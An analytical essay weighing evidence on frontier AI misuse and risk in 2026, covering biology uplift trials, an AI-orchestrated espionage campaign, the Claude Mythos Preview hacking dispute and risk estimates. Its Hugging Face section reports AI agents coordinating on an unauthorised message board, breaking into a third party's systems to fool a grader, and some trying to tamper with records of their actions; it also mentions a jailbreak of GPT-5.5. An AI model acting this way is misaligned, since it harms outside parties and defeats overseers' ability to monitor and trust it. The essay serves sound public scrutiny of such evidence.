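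They then pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between people and between tasks. They estimated that AI help multiplies the chance of success in a typical task by about 1.42. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval). The low end would mean that AI help reduces the chance of success by about a quarter, and the high end that it makes success more than two and a half times as likely. The estimated probability of any benefit was 85.5%. The researchers added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less trust than the comparison they had planned.

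The trial can't rule out a danger, mainly because it was too small for the success rates it produced. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the actual rates, if models doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would find a significant effect only about 36% of the time. If models tripled the odds, it would still miss the effect about a quarter of the time.

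The trial doesn't prove a danger either. The interval includes the possibility of no effect, and the participants had a much easier job than a real attacker. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to obtain materials, and practised the tasks separately without joining them into a single project. The pooled estimate does make it unlikely that mid-2025 models tripled or quadrupled a typical novice's success.

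Even if the effect is real, its importance depends on how often people succeed without AI. The pooled analysis put the gain for the three core tasks together at a factor of 1.32. Applied to the internet group's 6.6% success rate, that gives about 8.7%, or roughly two more successes for every hundred people who try. Whether that is trivial or alarming depends on how many people would try and what they could do next, neither of which the trial measured. The internet group's five successes also show that some novices could do this without AI, which makes the models' contribution smaller and the existing risk larger.

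Zhang and colleagues found a much bigger effect with models of about the same age. They gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The study had 57 participants, only ten of whom took the written tests, and a few participants found some of the questions online. Almost 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards, which matters for any argument that relies on access controls.

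The two results are compatible, because answering questions accurately is different from succeeding at a laboratory bench. Together they suggest that the models of 2025 helped much more with problems on a screen than with physical work. In Hong's trial, both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single model, perhaps because video is better at showing people what to do with their hands. But the models also made mistakes with on-screen problems, often giving wrong DNA sequences and recommending the wrong materials.

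The age of the models matters most here, because the trial ended in August 2025, only about two weeks after GPT-5 arrived. Newer models may well make fewer mistakes with sequences, which would remove one of the obstacles, but they can't supply manual skill. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, still describes the evidence on laboratory tasks as mixed. It also reports that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA, though a novice may still be unable to follow the instructions. No published laboratory trial appears to have repeated the experiment with 2026 models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. People who cite it to show that GPT-6 Astra is harmless, or cite Zhang's result to show that Astra is dangerous, are using evidence about different systems.

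### An espionage campaign

Reports of real misuse have an advantage over tests because they describe what people did outside a laboratory. One confirmed case shows that a kind of misuse is possible, but published cases can't show how common it is, because the public learns only of those that someone detects and chooses to report. Companies are more likely to describe an impressive attack than a hundred feeble ones, which exaggerates the danger. They also can't see criminals who run open models on their own computers, so the true number of cases may be much higher than the published number.

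In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described an operation that the company had detected two months earlier and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, the company claimed that the group had used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, against about 30 targets, and that the tool had done 80 to 90 percent of the intrusion work independently.

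Outside experts disagreed about what to make of this. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained to CyberScoop that the report contained no indicators of compromise. These are traces of an attack, such as network addresses or the fingerprints of malicious files, which other organisations can look for in their own systems. Without them, hardly anyone could check the report's account. He added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reported doubts about the degree of autonomy. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, agreed that the attacks themselves were "trivial", but told Live Science that critics who focused on this were missing the point, because the AI had largely coordinated the attacks by itself.

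Anthropic's account makes three claims that are best judged separately. It is quite believable that somebody used Claude for a hacking campaign, since the company can see how customers use its product and has little to gain from inventing a customer who abused it. The identity of the group is harder to accept on the company's word, because outsiders had almost no evidence to check it against. The figure of 80 to 90 percent for the model's share of the work depends on what is counted. If a person makes ten decisions and the model runs ninety commands, the model has performed 90 percent of the actions, but perhaps none of the important ones.

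Beaumont and Wilkes may both be right, because an attack can use old techniques and still be new in how little labour it takes. If they are, the report is poor evidence that AI makes new kinds of attack possible and somewhat better evidence that it reduces the labour needed for familiar ones, which could make them more common.

Anthropic's September *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes more cases, including a politically motivated hacker with stolen access keys, several people who were after money, and a spy working for a state. Each sustained a campaign against multiple victims that, in Anthropic's view, would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. Although these cases come from the same company, they make it harder to treat the 2025 campaign as a one-off. Anthropic also says investigators can no longer tell from an attack's sophistication who is behind it, which is a reason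 for caution about naming culprits.

### The Hugging Face incident

The evidence is much better for the break-in of July 2026, partly because the victim disclosed it first. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed an attack "by an autonomous AI agent" without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. Two companies with different interests therefore had separate records of the same events, and the one at fault had made an embarrassing admission.

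OpenAI also gave outside researchers access. Two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI and wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Their team took no payment and received about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning.

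OpenAI and independent firms found that about 1,200 AI agents communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them later joined an attack on Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The agents had been working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill with 898 tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of these tasks, and some may have no solution. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the board.

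The explanation for the attack changed as more evidence came in. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the models had been looking for the answers in Hugging Face's data and might not have considered this cheating. The August investigation found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, and most often joined the attack to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI still lists the search for solutions as a main cause, but agrees that the agents continued after they had the answers because of mistaken beliefs about the grader. It also quotes one agent's reasoning, which described the attack on a third party as "arguably unauthorized". That makes it difficult to maintain, as the July report suggested, that the models had no idea they were doing anything wrong.

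Some agents had tried to tamper with the records of their own actions, which could have made the transcripts unreliable. The investigators saw no sign that the agents had altered the original records behind the transcripts. The investigators also found that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, as opposed to the scoring program.

Greenblatt (2026) acknowledges the limits of the investigation in a summary with the same title. OpenAI had restricted it to the agents' behaviour, and almost all of the data came from 7 to 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May. The team didn't examine how well the safeguards worked or how far the security breach went, and it didn't check OpenAI's report, which it hadn't seen before publication. The public relies mostly on OpenAI's own account of the safeguards and the breach, although OpenAI's *Hugging Face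 Incident Technical Report* says that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, validated key findings.

This is about as good as evidence gets for the claim that AI agents can break into a real company's systems without anyone telling them to. It is much weaker evidence of how often that will happen, or of what an ordinary office assistant will do, because the conditions were unusual. The model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The agents had reduced safeguards and, in some cases, far more computing effort than customers can buy, and they were working on tasks that may have been impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

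But the incident may also understate the problem. OpenAI discovered the breach about a week late, even though one of its teams had seen some of the agents' unauthorised activity in May. If a company with access to all the logs can miss this for weeks, a lack of reports from other companies is not very reassuring. The Decoder writes that METR has documented dozens more cases of misbehaviour across all the major AI companies. METR wants developers to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst. If the logs also recorded how many agents had worked without trouble, sceptics could use them to show that misbehaviour is rare, if it is.

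### The damage so far

The last kind of evidence is the base rate, or how often something has happened in comparable past cases. Base rates are useful because vivid stories lead people to overestimate risk. For example, a reader who has just learned that 700 agents attacked a company may overlook the fact that the company is still in business.

John Halstead, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, uses the costs of past attacks to argue for calm in Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, an article written before the incidents of 2026. The costliest cyber attack in history may have been NotPetya, which did about $10 billion in damage. Other very large attacks usually cost hundreds of millions. Halstead argues that these losses, though large for the victims, are small on a global scale. If decades of attacks by criminals and hostile states have never done worse,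 anyone who predicts a catastrophe needs to explain what will be different.

The obvious reply is that future attackers will be different. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, says in the same article that society has never had such systems or used them in this way, "so there isn't a database for it", and that people might feel safer than they are. The past record shows what attackers did with the skills and staff they had, so it is a poor guide to future attacks if AI removes those limits. Even without AI, the record doesn't show how bad an event could be, because the worst one so far was also unprecedented when it happened.

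Véliz's reply also has a weakness, since people can call almost any new technology unprecedented. It shows that the base rate could be too low but not by how much, so it can't support a particular forecast. A stronger argument would need evidence that AI has removed a specific limit on past attacks.

Halstead did name such a limit. He thought that a serious attack required long stretches of independent work in unfamiliar systems, and that this was a very high bar for AI. Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, similarly said that when people told an AI to break into a network, the results were "not zero, but they're not great". That part of the argument is now out of date, because in the Hugging Face incident agents worked for days in systems they had never seen, and got in.

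The part about damage has held up better. OpenAI says that the agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face, which is far less than $10 billion in damage. Schneier also expects defenders to benefit more in the long run, because they can fix the flaws they find. He calls the period before then "kind of scary", and nothing in the public record of 2026 refutes him on either point.

Even so, the argument from NotPetya is about the size of single attacks, and the risk also depends on how many there are. Suppose an attack on that scale, costing $10 billion, happens once in ten years, for an average of $1 billion a year. If AI made such attacks happen every year, the average would rise to $10 billion, even though no single attack had broken the record. That would be a serious security risk for a hospital or an insurer, though someone worried about the end of civilisation would still consider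 the figure modest.

The comparison with NotPetya also covers only cyberattacks, one of the three threats, so critics can't use it to dismiss the whole case against frontier AI. Damage from past computer attacks can't be used to estimate what an engineered biological virus might do, and natural pandemics have killed millions of people. For AI systems that act on their own, there are almost no past incidents to learn from.

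## A worked case: the 2026 dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model to the public, because it was so good at hacking. Instead, Anthropic would give access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important code, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use. Thomas Friedman, a columnist at the New York Times, called the decision a "terrifying warning sign". The next day, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, gave three reasons for thinking the announcement was overblown.

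They were reacting to several claims at once. The announcement itself, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), contains at least four:

1. Mythos Preview finds serious flaws. Anthropic reported thousands of high-severity ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser.
2. It can exploit them, often with no human help after the first request.
3. It is far ahead of other models, and better at this work than all but the most skilled people.
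4. Severe harm would follow if anyone could use such a model without strong safeguards.

On the last point, Anthropic said the fallout "could be severe", a weaker claim than Friedman's readers probably took away, though withholding the model makes sense only if the harm is reasonably likely. The claims also need different evidence. A model might find thousands of flaws but be unable to exploit any, or exploit them very well but do little damage because defenders have the same tool.

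### Finding flaws

Anthropic could support the claim about finding flaws with a few examples that anyone could examine, because the software's maintainers had already fixed them. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. For 27 years, the flaw had made it possible for an attacker to crash a machine remotely. The model found it in a series of a thousand runs that cost less than $20,000 in total. Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old, and automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the flaw. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that it is not critical and would be hard to exploit.

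These cases show that the model can find flaws that people and automated tools have missed, but they number far fewer than thousands. Over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objected that outsiders could not check the company's claims. This was true for most of the flaws, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that some of their claims were hard to verify.

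As a partial remedy, they published hashes of their unpublished reports. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a document. Nobody can practically recover the document from its hash or write a different document with the same hash. When Anthropic eventually publishes a report, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company already had that exact report in April. But a hash doesn't show that the report is correct. As Carlini and colleagues point out, the files could even be empty.

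Some of the evidence about Mythos Preview can now be checked. The 22 May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that reviewers had examined 1,752 candidate flaws in open-source software that the model rated high or critical. Nearly all the reviewers came from six outside security firms. They judged 90.6% of the flaws real, and 62.4% both real and of high or critical severity. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had listed 37,966 candidate flaws. The outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2%. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, 3,225 of them without an outside check first, and knew of patches for 629. These later totals cover all Claude models, so they include flaws that Mythos Preview did not find.

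So most of the findings seem to be real, but the model's severity ratings have held up less well. In April, contractors who reviewed 198 reports agreed exactly with the model's rating 89% of the time. By September, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck could compare the model's ratings with the maintainers'. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the model had rated 91.5% of these flaws high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that high. The samples differ, which may explain part of the gap. Still, maintainers know their own software and don't work for Anthropic, so their ratings deserve more weight than the contractors'.

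Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws when the company's own ledger listed 202. This discrepancy is a good reason to distrust the exact totals, but it hardly affects the main claim. In May the model estimated that it had found 6,202 high or critical flaws in open-source code. If only half of them deserve that rating, the model still found about 3,100.

### Exploiting them

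An exploit is code or input that uses a flaw to do something the software should forbid. To measure how well Mythos Preview could write exploits, Carlini and colleagues gave it a set of known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. It produced working exploits 181 times. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model, had produced two in several hundred attempts.

The first reason in Marcus's *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* is that this test had "sandboxing" turned off. A browser's sandbox keeps an attacker who has taken over one part of the browser from reaching the rest of the computer. Marcus is right that it was off, as a footnote in Anthropic's own post acknowledges. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a hostile post on the blog flyingpenguin, argues from Anthropic's documentation for the model that the result depends largely on two flaws,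 and that the model's success rate on the others was only about 4%. If so, the 181 successes represent far fewer than 181 different ways into Firefox.

But Anthropic had other evidence. The model found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, and wrote an exploit that let a stranger on the internet take full control of a server. Nobody helped it after the first request, and the system's normal defences were on. The flaw was unusually easy to exploit because the standard protections against this kind of attack did not cover that part of the code. Anthropic also reported browser attacks that did escape the sandbox, at least one with some help from its researchers. These attacks would directly answer Marcus's objection, but outsiders couldn't examine them in April because the flaws were still unpatched.

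Carlini and colleagues also report failures. In several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, the model found a number of flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but it could not exploit any of them because of the kernel's layers of defence. Its successful attacks on Linux required the attacker to already have an account on the machine.

The best independent evidence comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker has to complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Opus 4.6.

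The test conditions favored the model. AISI gave it access to a network that nobody was defending, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it was inside, but that its success against well-defended ones was uncertain. Friedman had feared that every criminal and terrorist group would be able to hack any major infrastructure, but AISI's results don't show that.

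In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos. It completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, that gap is weak evidence on its own, because two models that each succeeded 45% of the time would differ by three or more in about a quarter of such comparisons. Results from a second simulation, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system called Cooling Tower, strengthen the evidence. The newer version solved it in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model, including the earlier Mythos, had solved it before, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

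### How far ahead it was

Marcus's other two reasons were that open models could already do a fair amount of what Mythos Preview did, and that Mythos Preview was only incrementally better than its recent predecessors. About a week after the announcement, Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, collected early tests by outsiders that suggested the same. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, he noted that Anthropic had already credited Opus 4.6 with finding over 500 unknown flaws. On a well-known benchmark, Opus 4.6 had scored 66.6% and Mythos Preview 83.1%, which he called solid incremental progress. He suggested that the new model might be little more than Opus 4.6 tuned to do better on a handful of benchmarks.

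Much of this case depends on an experiment by AISLE, a security start-up, which took flaws from Anthropic's announcement and showed them to small, cheap models. All eight models it tested detected the FreeBSD flaw. But AISLE had given them the function that contained the flaw, often with a hint about what to look for, whereas Mythos Preview had started from the whole codebase. A reader made this objection in a comment on Newport's article, quoting AISLE's report. AISLE concedes the point there but argues that well-designed software around a model can narrow the search in the same way. That may be true, but the experiment didn't test it. Marcus did mention that the open models got a simplified version of the task.

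The same reader noticed that Newport had counted the experiment twice, citing it once from Hugging Face's chief executive, who was only passing it on, and once from Stanislav Fort, who had run it. This mistake is easy to make when news moves fast, and it can make one result look like a consensus.

By June, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had published *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of how well models write exploits. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5). The intervals overlap, and Anthropic had supported the development of two of the benchmarks behind the jump. Even so, at least for exploits, the estimate is hard to reconcile with Marcus's view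 that the model was only an incremental improvement.

Epoch AI also says that other people thought the two models were equal because some comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, which performed close to GPT-5.5. Anthropic's partners had received a stronger version. The Decoder's headline, *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, was fair given the results available at the time.

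Anthropic's lead in finding flaws is much less clear. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of newly recorded high-severity and critical flaws was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But these organisations also had a lot of free computing to use, and an older model with the same amount might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, Mythos Preview reported five flaws, but only one was real, and it was minor. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better than the AI tools he had used before.

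Schneier goes further in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, calling it "just not true" that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models. Epoch AI, more cautiously, thinks the model's advantage probably lies in raising fewer false alarms and picking out the flaws that matter. Garrity's later comparison of severity ratings casts some doubt on the second advantage, but fewer false alarms would still save maintainers time.

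Whether Mythos Preview was on trend also depends on which trend is used. In February, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* found that both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded that rate, though it was unclear whether a new, faster trend had begun. This counts against Marcus. But GPT-5.5 beat the trend within weeks of Mythos Preview, which counts against the idea that Anthropic had something no rival was close to.

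### Whether release would have caused severe harm

Nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April. The nearest thing to a test is OpenAI's public release of GPT-5.5, which had safeguards and was about as good at hacking as the early Mythos. Experts at AISI took six hours to find a jailbreak (a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards) that worked on every malicious hacking request they tried. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked. Even so, no catastrophe followed the release.

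This is probably the critics' best evidence. It has limits, because most criminals are less skilled than AISI's testers, and the version of Mythos Preview that partners received was better at writing exploits. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic worried most about the model's ability to combine partial exploits into complete attacks, more than about its ability to find flaws.

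On 9 June, Anthropic released two models that, according to *Behold Mythos!*, are identical except for their safeguards. Selected partners got Claude Mythos 5, while the public got Claude Fable 5, which refuses requests about hacking, biology and chemistry or passes them to a weaker model. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, took this as vindication because the world had not ended and a model deemed too dangerous in April was now on sale. He called the pattern "scare, hype, release".

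He is a little unfair here. Anthropic had written in April that it hoped to release such models once it had safeguards for them, and the public version had them. But the timing gives him some support. On 22 May, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse, and it released Fable 5 18 days later. Anthropic may have made fast progress or lowered its standards, and outsiders had little way to tell which. Khlaaf's objection still applied, since Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results.

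Simula also reports that the US government then barred foreign nationals from using either model, citing immediate national security concerns, and that Anthropic shut both down for everyone to comply. The order shows that some officials were worried, but not that they were right. It also interrupted the best available experiment on what happens when the public gets a model of this class with safeguards. By October, Anthropic was offering a successor, Mythos 5.1, to security professionals who passed its checks.

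Data on real attacks in the first half of 2026 are fairly reassuring. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) identified 495 flaws first seen exploited in those six months. That was equal to 1.4% of the number of flaws published in the period, down from 1.9% a year earlier, though the ratio can fall even as more flaws are exploited if the number published grows faster. Attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI tools, or 1.3%. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* notes that this is roughly the same as the overall rate. Recorded Future (2026), which analyses security threats, judged that most attackers who used AI were adding it to their existing methods. Rapid7 (2026), which sells security services, was more alarmed and warned that attackers were developing ways to exploit flaws too fast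 for traditional patching to keep up.

These figures can't show what an unrestricted release would have done. VulnCheck could count an AI-found flaw only if somebody had made it public, and a criminal who found one with Mythos Preview would have kept it secret. Also, models of this class were on general sale for only a few weeks of the period.

### The GPT-2 precedent

Marcus compares the affair with OpenAI's decision in February 2019 to hold back the largest version of GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text. OpenAI feared people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Some of the people behind the 2019 announcement, including Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, later moved to Anthropic. Marcus thinks they have been doing the same thing for seven years.

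The warnings about GPT-2 and Mythos Preview rested on very different evidence, although the two cases look alike from outside. In both, a company called its own product dangerous, got a great deal of attention and later sold or released something similar. OpenAI was worried about how readers and propagandists would behave, which nobody could test in advance. Anthropic's warning was about exploits, and a second laboratory can run an exploit to find out whether it gives the attacker control of the machine. AISI published its results on Mythos Preview on 13 April, six days after the announcement. Memex's *Anthropic's Mythos AI heralds a new era of cybersecurity* (2026), which also compares the two cases, points out that these results largely supported Anthropic's assessment. It concludes that Anthropic was probably both hyping a product and acting responsibly.

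Anthropic's delay also gave software makers a chance to patch flaws before attackers learned of them, whereas OpenAI had no equivalent way to make the public less susceptible to fake news in nine months. OpenAI eventually released the full GPT-2, so people could see whether the feared harm occurred. It apparently didn't, which is good evidence that the 2019 warning was exaggerated. But this is only slight evidence about Mythos Preview, which has very different abilities and which Anthropic never released without restrictions.

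### How patching removes the evidence

Suppose that Mythos Preview finds a flaw in a browser and the browser's maker fixes it the following week. If no attack follows, we can't tell whether the fix prevented one or whether no criminal would ever have found the flaw. The better the prevention works, the more imaginary the danger looks afterwards. The year 2000 computer bug was similar. Programmers spent years correcting dates, little went wrong, and people still argue about how much of the work was necessary.

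Anthropic's supporters can easily abuse this point. If they count every attack as proof that the danger was real and every quiet month as proof that the precautions worked, nothing could count against the warning. A quiet month supports the precautions only if they were extensive enough to make a difference, and the patching so far has not been. By 2 November, Anthropic knew of patches for only about 12% of the flaws it had reported to open-source projects. It may have missed some, and big companies like Mozilla have fixed many others in their own products. But patches can't explain why nobody attacked through the flaws that are still open. More likely, attackers don't know about those flaws, have easier methods, or lack a model this good. If they have easier methods, that would suggest the warning was exaggerated, whereas if they lack such a model, withholding it has worked.

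A patch can also increase the danger at first, because it shows attackers where the flaw was. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) notes that much real harm comes from flaws that are already public but that some users have not yet patched. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that in the paper's tests, Mythos Preview turned newly disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working exploits within hours, when such work used to take weeks. If attacks on flaws that Anthropic had helped to fix rose suddenly in the days after each patch, that would be evidence of the danger that patching had not removed.

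Researchers can recover some of the lost evidence in other ways. They can install the unpatched version of a program in a laboratory and see whether the exploit works and how much skill it requires. They can compare the number of break-ins at projects that received early help with the number at similar projects that didn't. They can also ask both sides to write down beforehand how many attacks they expect if a similar model becomes public. The laboratory test can show that a flaw was exploitable, which is most of what Anthropic claimed about individual flaws, but it can't show that anyone would have exploited it.

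### Verdicts

The table includes Newport's counter-claim, because a critic's explanation needs evidence too.

| Claim | Verdict in April 2026 | Verdict in December 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview finds serious flaws | Partly supported | Supported | In April outsiders could examine only a few examples. Reviewers have since confirmed thousands of flaws from Claude models, though maintainers rate far fewer of them as severe than the model does. |
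| It can exploit them | Partly supported | Supported for weakly defended targets | It wrote working exploits for real software and took over a simulated network, but AISI's tests had no active defenders. |
| It was far ahead of other models | Partly supported | Partly supported | Epoch AI puts it about seven months ahead of the trend, mostly on tests of writing exploits. Nobody has shown a clear lead in finding flaws for the same money, and GPT-5.5 was close behind. |
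| Unrestricted public release would have caused severe harm | Undecidable | Undecidable | It never happened. GPT-5.5 led to no catastrophe, but it was weaker at writing exploits and had some safeguards. |
| It was little more than Opus 4.6 tuned for a few benchmarks | Unsupported | Unsupported | The main experiment behind this view gave small models the flawed code directly, and AISI measured a substantial improvement over Opus 4.6 in its own simulation. |

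## Putting numbers on the risk, and when not to

Anthropic had to decide whether to release Mythos Preview without knowing what would follow, so it needed some idea of how likely severe harm was. Many people in this dispute put numbers on such risks. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, wrote that he put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

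This is a subjective probability, a measure of one person's confidence. Hubinger is saying, roughly, that he finds extinction more likely than drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten. Humanity's survival to 2036 wouldn't show he was wrong, because he also thought survival was more likely than extinction. We can only check forecasters over many predictions. If they are well calibrated, about one in ten of the events they give a 10% chance will happen.

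The number also leaves a lot out. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) sets Hubinger's estimate beside two others. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% but gave no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These figures can't show which of the three men is most worried, because they don't all cover the same period or assume the same conditions. Suppose Williams thinks there is a 50% chance of regulation or a slowdown, and that either would cut the risk to 10%. His overall estimate would then be 40%, lower than Irving's.

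Small changes in wording matter too. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", but the summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article has "this decade", which brings his deadline forward by about six years.

People also mean different things by catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes between biological extinction, the permanent loss of civilisation, and irreversible disempowerment, in which people survive but no longer control their future. An attack on a hospital network is none of these, so someone can give extinction a probability of 0.1% and still think frontier AI is a serious security risk.

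### Multiplying along a chain

One way to justify a risk estimate is to estimate the probability of each premise in the argument and multiply. In the hospital warning, premises 2 to 6 are the five steps from a criminal's wish to a successful attack. If each step has a probability of 80%, the probability of the attack is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If each has a probability of 50%, the result is about 3%. Moderate disagreement about each step can therefore produce a tenfold disagreement about the conclusion.

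The multiplication is correct only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. For three steps, the rule is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Suppose someone asks an expert how likely it is that any unskilled criminals will attack a hospital within two years, and she says 50%. If she then learns that several have already got a model to help them plan such an attack, she should give a higher figure, because they have shown they are determined. Premise 4 needs the higher figure.

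Steps are often linked because they depend on the same unknown. In an invented example, five steps all depend on whether a powerful model without safeguards becomes freely available, which has a 50% chance. If it does, each step has a 90% chance, and if it doesn't, each has a 10% chance. Someone who estimates each step separately will give it 50%, multiply the five together, and get about 3%. The right answer is about 30%, because there is a 50% chance that the model becomes available, and the chance of all five steps happening is then 0.9⁵, or 59%.

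A critic can also lower the estimate by splitting the argument into more steps. Say that premise 3, that some criminals get the model to help, has a probability of 80%. The critic splits it into four steps: the criminals get access, disguise their request, avoid a ban and receive a usable answer. At 80% each, the four together come to 41%, even though there is no new evidence. Each step would need about 95% to match the original 80%. People hesitate to write 95% next to something that sounds uncertain, so estimates for arguments with many steps tend to be too low.

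A chain also describes only one path. Criminals who can't get past one company's safeguards may try another company's model. Ten independent paths with a 3% chance each give a 26% chance that at least one succeeds. Worried people can inflate the total by listing more and more scenarios and giving each 1% or 2%, because a lower number would seem rash.

A sensible check is to estimate the conclusion directly as well as step by step. If the two answers differ a lot, one of them is wrong, and looking for the mistake is often more useful than either number. The formula can't reveal the mistake, because it is true whatever numbers go into it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* likewise calls its own expression for the chance of catastrophe an identity that supplies no numerical estimate.

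### The figures people cite

Most people who quote a figure for AI researchers in general take it from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed them since 2016. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, reports answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

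The main question was how likely it is that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (wording from the 2023 survey, as reproduced in Kauk (2026), *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

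The question covers futures in which people survive without power as well as those in which everyone dies, so the median is not the chance that AI kills everyone, though people often quote it that way. The question also sets no deadline, so the 10% is not comparable with Hubinger's. The median is not a consensus either. In 2023, the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%, and the high ones pulled the mean up to 16.2%, more than three times the median.

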